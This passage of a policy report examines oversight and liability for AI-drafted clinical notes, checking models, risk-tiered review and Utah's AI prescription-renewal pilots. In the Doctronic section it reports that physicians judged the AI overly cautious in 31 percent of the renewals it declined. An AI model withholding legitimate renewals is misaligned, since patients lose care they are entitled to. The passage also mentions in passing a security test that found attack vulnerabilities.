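Sampling works worst for rare, severe mistakes. If an audit of 750 notes finds no reversed drug allergies, for example, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.4 percent (the upper limit is estimated by dividing three by the sample size). In a practice that produces 7,500 notes a year, that would mean up to 30 notes with this error.

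### When the signer can't check everything

Doctors' groups object that the signature makes a clinician responsible for text that no one in that position could fully verify, while the company that built the software bears little or no liability.

Shryock reports that in nearly every scenario the physician who signs an AI-generated note is liable, and vendors' contracts typically limit the company's share. Legal commentators cite the "captain of the ship" doctrine, under which the physician in charge is responsible for any mistake they could have caught. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities avoided liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A scribe vendor can put the same term in its contract. An approval gate would strengthen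 the vendor's defence, because the log would prove that the doctor approved the note's exact wording.

How often this will matter is unclear. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe, but Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady "that doesn't mean there are zero". Unutzer explains in *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* that a claim is unlikely after any single visit because the software has to make a clinically significant error, the physician has to miss it, the note has to fall below the standard of care, and the error has to harm the patient. The risk adds up across thousands of visits, particularly where the next clinician has never met the patient and relies on the chart.

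The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to shift some of that risk. Its October 2026 framework divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses, as Bruce reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026). In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. According to Bettelheim, the AMA would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require a specific product.

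Such a law would probably not help a doctor who signed "no known drug allergies" unread, because using a scribe "as intended" normally includes reading its draft. The AMA's example fits a chart summariser better. In it, a plausible recommendation rests on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. A doctor who heard about the hives could have corrected the scribe, but a doctor reading a summary can't notice a discharge letter that the software never opened without searching the chart and losing the time the summary was meant to save.

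The AMA's position is also a little awkward. It holds that AI can't be licensed as a physician, as the title of its article *Who can be licensed as a physician?* suggests, and it argued in the Washington recording case that only the final note reflects the physician's professional judgement. That makes it hard to argue in another case that the physician isn't responsible for the note's errors. The AMA could avoid this conflict by limiting that claim to errors that a reasonable reviewer couldn't have found.

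Others reply that clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign. Matt concedes that many frontline clinicians had no say in adopting a scribe, but told *Medical Economics* that "they still signed it, and so it's still their responsibility". ProAssurance, the malpractice insurer, tells doctors to expect requests for EHR metadata in most cases, which would show if someone opened and signed a note within two seconds. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, disagrees and told Bettelheim that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

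Much of this dispute treats who vouches for a note and who pays for an undetectable error as one question, but a clinic can settle them separately. Patients need someone who was at the visit to vouch for the note, and that can only be the clinician. Payment for undetectable errors is a matter for contracts and insurance. A clinic that requires its doctors to use a scribe could agree in writing to cover them for mistakes they had no way to spot, such as an interpreter's mistranslation. It should also schedule time for review, because booking thirty visits with no time to read the notes in effect means that nobody will check them, whatever the clinic's policy requires.

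### Risk tiers, checking models and audits

A clinic can require a doctor's signature on every note but vary how closely the doctor reviews each one. The doctor might read six lines and sign after a routine blood pressure check. If the visit changed a drug, the signing screen might require the doctor to answer questions about the dose and allergies before signing.

The rule that assigns each note to a review tier should use facts from outside the draft, such as the type of visit, the orders the doctor placed and any drug name in the transcript. A draft that omits a patient's penicillin reaction looks like a note for a patient with no relevant allergy, so if the rule used the draft, the error would lower the level of review. The model's confidence score has the same problem, because it can be high when the draft is wrong.

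Some states set different automation rules for different insurance tasks. According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), Arizona requires a health plan's medical director to review each denial for lack of medical necessity individually. Texas bars automated systems from making such adverse decisions, even in part, but allows them for administrative support. These laws require a person where a mistake would deny the patient care. Clinical notes have no equally safe type of error, because a missing allergy can lead to a reaction and a false one can deny a patient the best antibiotic for years.

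A checking model costs little to run on every note, but it may catch fewer errors than advertised if it makes the same mistakes as the scribe. Suppose an AI scribe makes 60 serious errors in 1,000 notes, and the checker catches 80 percent of errors when its failures are independent of the scribe's. A buyer would expect 12 errors to remain. If half of the 60 come from a misreading that both models share, the checker misses all 30 of those and 6 of the others, leaving 36.

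A checking model from a different developer may share fewer of the drafting model's misreadings. To catch a dropped "not", it would also have to transcribe the audio again with different speech software. No checker can add information that nobody said aloud. Fox and colleagues also found that model judges barely beat guessing on omissions, which is another reason to use a checker for warnings and leave the approval to the doctor.

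Random audits can measure how well review works, but they are a poor replacement for it. Each month, a clinic could select a few visits in advance, keep the audio until an auditor has compared it with the signed note, and then delete it. The results would show how many errors get past both the scribe and the doctor, and whether the blood pressure notes belong in the lightest tier.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, recommended in voluntary guidance that hospitals keep checking the quality of AI tools after they start using them. An accredited hospital that follows the guidance would still have to comply with Medicare's signature rule.

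### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is testing AI that is meant to eventually prescribe without a doctor approving each case. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for companies under written agreements. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three pilots the state added this autumn could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review.

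The oldest pilot, from the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. A patient confirms their identity online and answers a chatbot's questions, and the system looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the patient to a doctor. Nolla Health's pilot goes further by issuing first prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin. The ASCO AI in Oncology article *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of Nolla Health's pilot, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the stages of Doctronic's.

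| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI prescribes | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | First prescriptions and refills of topical acne drugs |
| First stage | A physician approves every renewal | A physician approves every prescription, for up to 100 patients |
| Second stage | Physicians check 10 percent of cases | The AI prescribes alone for 500 patients, with a daily physician review afterwards |
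| Third stage | Physicians check random samples | Physicians check a sample each week |

Seven months after its launch, Doctronic was still in the first stage. Nolla's pilot began in September and runs until October 5, 2027. Neither had yet published results from prescribing without case-by-case approval.

Doctronic's results for the first five months come from its own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, another physician looked at the case, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. That figure somewhat overstates agreement because only disagreements got a second review, which could only raise the rate. Physicians judged the AI overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it declined to renew. Fierce Healthcare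 notes that the sample is small, and the state has started an independent review.

In spring 2026, the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but no robust evidence of benefit. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate attack. A doctor still authorised every request at that stage, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

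Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They objected that the state hadn't consulted the board and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state kept the pilot running and later set up a joint working group with the board.

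Renewing a prescription is a much narrower task than writing a note. A clinician has already chosen the drug, the system can check the prescription against the pharmacy database, and there are few possible answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list of eligible drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. For three drugs that affect clotting, it proposes asking about bleeding before each refill and sending any patient who answers "yes" to a physician. People set these restrictions in advance, drug by drug. Nobody can write such a list for visit notes, because a patient may mention a symptom such as hives during any visit.

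Prescriptions also go to a pharmacist, who can see that AI generated a renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits. A filed note, by contrast, goes straight to readers who assume that someone has checked it.

Liability also shifted toward the company. In its terms of service, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewal decisions, reasoning that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. A scribe vendor that wants its notes filed unsigned should expect the same demand, and its willingness to accept would be a fair test of its confidence in the product.

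A state can't waive federal law, as Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology when discussing Nolla's pilot. Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's refills, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Medicare's signature rule for hospitals is also federal, so Utah couldn't use the same kind of agreement to let a hospital file unsigned notes.

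Automated prescription renewals could eventually rely on automated notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their EHR data, partly because a chart may list drug reactions that pharmacy records don't show. If the chart came from a clinic that filed AI-drafted notes unsigned, a false allergy entry could influence a renewal before anyone had read it.
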